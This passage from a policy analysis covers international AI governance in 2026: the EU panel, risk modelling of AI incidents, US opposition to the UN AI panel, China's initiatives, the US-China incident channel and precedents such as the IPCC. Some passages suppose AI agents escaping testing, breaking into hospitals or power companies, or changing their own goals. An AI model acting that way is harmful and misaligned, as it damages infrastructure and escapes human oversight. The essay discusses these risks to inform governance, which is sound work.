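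The timing and the report of expert advice are some evidence that the panel influenced the Commission's questions. But Commission officials had said on 31 July that they might follow up the incidents formally, so they could have sent similar questions without the panel. Minutes that traced a particular question to the October meeting would be better evidence.

The law also leaves a gap for unreleased models. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would apply the rules to a model in testing only if it escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Companies could challenge that interpretation in court, so the experts cannot yet be sure whether the Commission could act on an alert about an unreleased model.

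### Estimating risk from incomplete evidence

Even if a panel had better access, someone would still have to work out what the scattered test results and incident reports imply about the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to do this, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. It concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control.

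A risk model breaks a disaster into steps and estimates how likely each one is. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that criminals will use an AI system to attack a hospital this year, a 20 per cent chance that the system gets in if they do, and a 10 per cent chance that the hospital then fails to stop the attack. Multiplying the three gives a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack. If reports of other incidents showed that AI systems got in on half of their attempts, the estimate would rise to 2.5 per cent. A panel therefore needs to hear about incidents, including those that caused no damage.

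Nuclear engineers have used this approach since the 1970s. They can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues warn that nobody can do the same for a general-purpose AI system. The steps may also depend on one another. An AI system that is good at breaking into a hospital's network may also be good at avoiding detection, in which case simple multiplication would make the risk look too small. A Bayesian network, one of the two methods the paper compares, can represent such connections and update its estimates with new evidence. But it needs many more estimates, and experts often struggle to supply good ones.

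Jackson and colleagues treat using several risk models together as an open question. A panel could be more confident in similar estimates from two teams working separately than in one team's estimate, and it could use a large difference to identify which assumptions to examine. But agreement would mean little if both teams had relied on the same company's test results. The teams would need independent tests and shared information about incidents, such as the registry that about 400 scientists proposed in October might provide.

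The paper also calls for tiered disclosure and for institutions that can keep risk models up to date. A testing institute with permanent staff is better suited to that work than a panel whose members have other jobs. The institute could revise an estimate whenever a developer reported an incident, and give the panel enough detail to check the assumptions without publishing the company's secrets. The EU panel would be a sensible place to try this, because three of its members can already read confidential documents and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who contributed to the paper, is on the panel.

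## Can such a body work without the United States?

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The panel published its first report less than five months later, so American opposition did not stop it from working. But many governments want an AI body to do more than write reports, and most of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters is in the United States.

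### What the US government objects to

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind". She called the panel and the Global Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the organisation should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also argued that AI technologies would determine economic and strategic competition this century. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) names her as Lauren Lovelace and quotes her saying that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate".

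Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave a more practical reason at the New Delhi summit eight days later. He said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI because AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

In September, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express. He thought international bodies should help countries share best practices and build their own expertise. According to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, he added that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new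 global structures.

The US government instead offers other countries a direct relationship. *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025) describes an order to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, packages that run from chips to finished applications. Kratsios said he hoped AI would become a tool of bilateral diplomacy.

American policy has changed since March 2024, when the United States, under Joe Biden, led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. A later president could change the policy again.

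### How strong are the objections?

Lawmakers sometimes write rules for AI before they understand it. The EU, for example, had to rework its draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. A global body might take longer to correct such a mistake, since UN members needed eleven months just to agree on the scientific panel's terms.

But the panel cannot make rules. In response to an earlier speech by Kratsios, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that regulation stays with sovereign states, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Kratsios's argument that governments should not govern what they do not understand is also a reason to want a scientific panel, since few governments have experts of their own who can explain AI to them.

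Gill is right about the panel's current mandate, but American officials may reasonably expect the UN to ask for more later. The panel's first report was already more than descriptive in places, and by November António Guterres was asking for a framework with independent oversight.

Guterres has also answered the charge that global bodies slow useful technology. He told the New Delhi summit that science-based governance is "not a brake on progress", because governments that know what AI systems can do can replace crude rules with ones that fit the risk (AFP's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI as leaders weigh message* (2026)). No UN body has held back a model so far, but the US government has, by telling developers to keep new models from British testers. No international agency licenses models, though one that did might well be slow.

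Whether the fear of giving rivals influence is justified depends even more on a body's powers. The UN panel includes two Chinese experts and one Russian, along with two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer. If the panel could inspect laboratories, American companies would have good reason to worry about their secrets, but at present it has no right to see any company's documents. By opposing the panel from outside, the US government may lose influence over the questions it studies. Other governments will discuss those questions when they review the panel's mandate.

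### American companies and their government

American companies have taken part in several initiatives that their government stayed out of. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, and executives from Nvidia and Amazon joined the AI for Good Global Commission, which has no American official. Both Americans on the UN panel come from universities, but American companies employ some of its other members, such as Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, who is French, and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, who is Italian.

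At a Security Council meeting in September, Dario Amodei asked governments to agree on common standards for testing and on ways to verify what models can do, while Kratsios opposed new global structures.

Companies can give an international body test results, staff time and money without a treaty, but they cannot promise anything their government forbids. The EU and Britain found this when American officials blocked their access to new models. A body that relies on American companies therefore needs the American government to at least tolerate it.

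The US government accepts some outside checks on developers. Under the White House accord, six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. An international panel could use whatever those auditors publish.

### What China wants

China voted for the UN panel's members and asked them to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) as a core issue. In September 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, had backed "a central role" for the UN in AI governance and opposed "unilateralism and protectionism", probably alluding to American limits on chip exports.

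China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its planned work, such as joint research and teaching, does not need American consent. Poorer countries can benefit from the work, and China can gain customers and political support, much as the United States hopes to do with its export packages.

WAICO shows that governments can set up an AI organisation without the United States. It is much weaker evidence that they could regulate frontier AI without US participation, because inspection is not among WAICO's reported tasks. China also did not join the September call for compulsory testing or sign the Paris Call. So far it has supported international bodies that do not restrict its own developers.

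Some Chinese advisers would accept firmer safety rules but oppose a general slowdown. After Amodei and Sam Altman urged caution again on 30 November, Gao Wen of China's national AI advisory committee told a forum in Hong Kong that development mattered most. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Neither man speaks for the government, but incident reporting is also the issue on which Chinese and American officials have come closest to agreement.

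### The dialogue between the United States and China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first talks in September 2026. At the summit that followed in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese call them the China-US AI Dialogue.

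The channel is meant to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick warning would give them another explanation, although they would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that before the United States and China could share reports of AI incidents, each would need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious ones. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and probably employ technical staff to handle the reports. The American government is still working out reporting protocols with its developers, so it may not yet learn of every incident.

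Chinese commentators close to the talks had a similar list. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 expected negotiators to discuss what counts as a major risk, how soon each side must report an incident, and what happens if it does not. A person involved on the Chinese side said the September talks had been too short to settle such details.

In November, Bessent added that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If they do, Chinese and American evaluators could begin to compare methods. That is also the work of the international testing network, which includes the United States but not China.

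Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the meeting mentioned the agreement, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that nobody has explained how much involvement is enough. It could mean that a commander approves a whole operation or has to confirm every strike.

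Biden and Xi reached an understanding in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more but is even harder to check.

The next round of the AI talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the United States and China to focus on accidents that cause serious harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data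 centres abroad.

The dialogue could still let governments warn each other about incidents they would never describe in a public report, which the UN panel cannot do. But the dialogue leaves out every other country. An AI agent that escaped in California could just as easily damage a hospital in Kenya, and the Kenyan government would have no claim to a warning.

### What other bodies have managed without a leading power

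#### Shared evidence

The IPCC is the closest test of whether a scientific panel can continue without the United States. In January 2026, Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. American officials had already stayed away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. That month, NASA ended a contract for staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions, although NASA's chief scientist helped lead the group.

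American scientists can still write for the IPCC, because observer organisations can nominate them. A group of American universities began organising nominations with the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, and the seventh assessment has American authors. Government scientists are harder to replace, and university researchers have to find travel money that the government used to provide.

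Losing American funding would be a problem for such a body but would probably not force it to close. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, and the United States was long one of its largest donors. When the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017, European governments increased their contributions. The UN's AI panel faces less financial risk because it never relied on American government money.

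A panel can therefore keep producing evidence without the American government if it has other donors and can still reach American researchers. Its influence over American policy suffers more, because other governments cannot remind American officials that they approved a climate summary if those officials did not take part.

#### Help for smaller states

Governments can also train officials and pay for tests in local languages without the United States. The UN's network of training centres is an early example. Providing equipment is harder, because the US government controls exports of the most advanced chips and the proposed UN fund for AI still has no named donors. Smaller states may end up choosing between Chinese and American offers. India, which hosted the 2026 summit, joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies for AI.

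#### Conditions on market access

The EU can require American companies to meet its rules before they sell AI in Europe, whatever the US government thinks of global governance. A group of countries that adopted the same conditions would be harder to ignore because it would offer a larger market. But companies can also withhold their products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its Llama models out of the EU and blamed uncertainty about European rules.

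A dispute over aviation shows what can happen when a leading power objects. From 2012, the EU wanted airlines to pay for the greenhouse gases from all flights to and from Europe, even those emitted outside European airspace. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply, and China told its airlines not to take part. In November 2012, the EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights but kept it for flights within Europe. A rule that required American developers to change how they train models in the United States might meet the same resistance, but a rule about models sold in Europe would be easier to defend.

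#### Inspection of laboratories

No outsider can inspect a laboratory in California if the American government refuses. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows that observers can still monitor some activity from a distance. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. Its organisation already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

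The comparison slightly overstates how well a body can work without the United States, which hosts some of the monitoring stations and helps pay for them. An AI body could test released models and collect public incident reports without American help. But it would have no equivalent of a seismic station for detecting a dangerous experiment inside a company, because software produces no comparable signal that another country can measure.

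#### Limits on development

Limits on how powerful AI models may become would need both the United States and China to take part. A treaty among all other countries would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Even if China joined, three-quarters of that computing power would remain outside the treaty.

Members may also leave a treaty if they think it costs them more than it costs their competitors. The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and China, as a developing country, had no limit. Canada withdrew in 2011 and complained that the treaty did not cover the two largest emitters. A country with a promising AI company could make the same complaint about a limit that the company's American and Chinese rivals did not have to follow.

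### Two openings in 2027

In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would make control of AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews.

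The G20's advantages for this purpose are that both AI powers, the United States and China, already belong and that members can reach agreements without a treaty. G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board at their London summit in April 2009, during a financial crisis and with American support. The board coordinates financial rules and has its members review one another. The G20 also endorsed its voluntary AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term.

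G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, so American officials could block a text they disliked. The other members could go ahead anyway, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration despite a US boycott of the summit. But a declaration on AI standards without the United States would have little authority over the most important AI companies.

Britain might do better to begin with work that the Trump administration already accepts. American officials favour shared best practices, still take part in the testing network and are discussing incident reports with China. A G20 agreement on what counts as a serious incident, and on how quickly governments should warn one another, would extend that work to countries outside the talks with China. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has said that countries could monitor models in different ways. That flexibility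 would make an agreement easier for the United States to accept than the single set of standards Miliband described.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in the first half of 2027. More countries attend these summits than belong to the G20, and companies attend too, but earlier summits produced mostly voluntary promises. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, told AFP that governance usually starts with "shared language" about which risks matter and which thresholds are unacceptable. Smaller states could reasonably use the Geneva summit to say which incidents they want to be told about, before the G20 members settle the wording without them.
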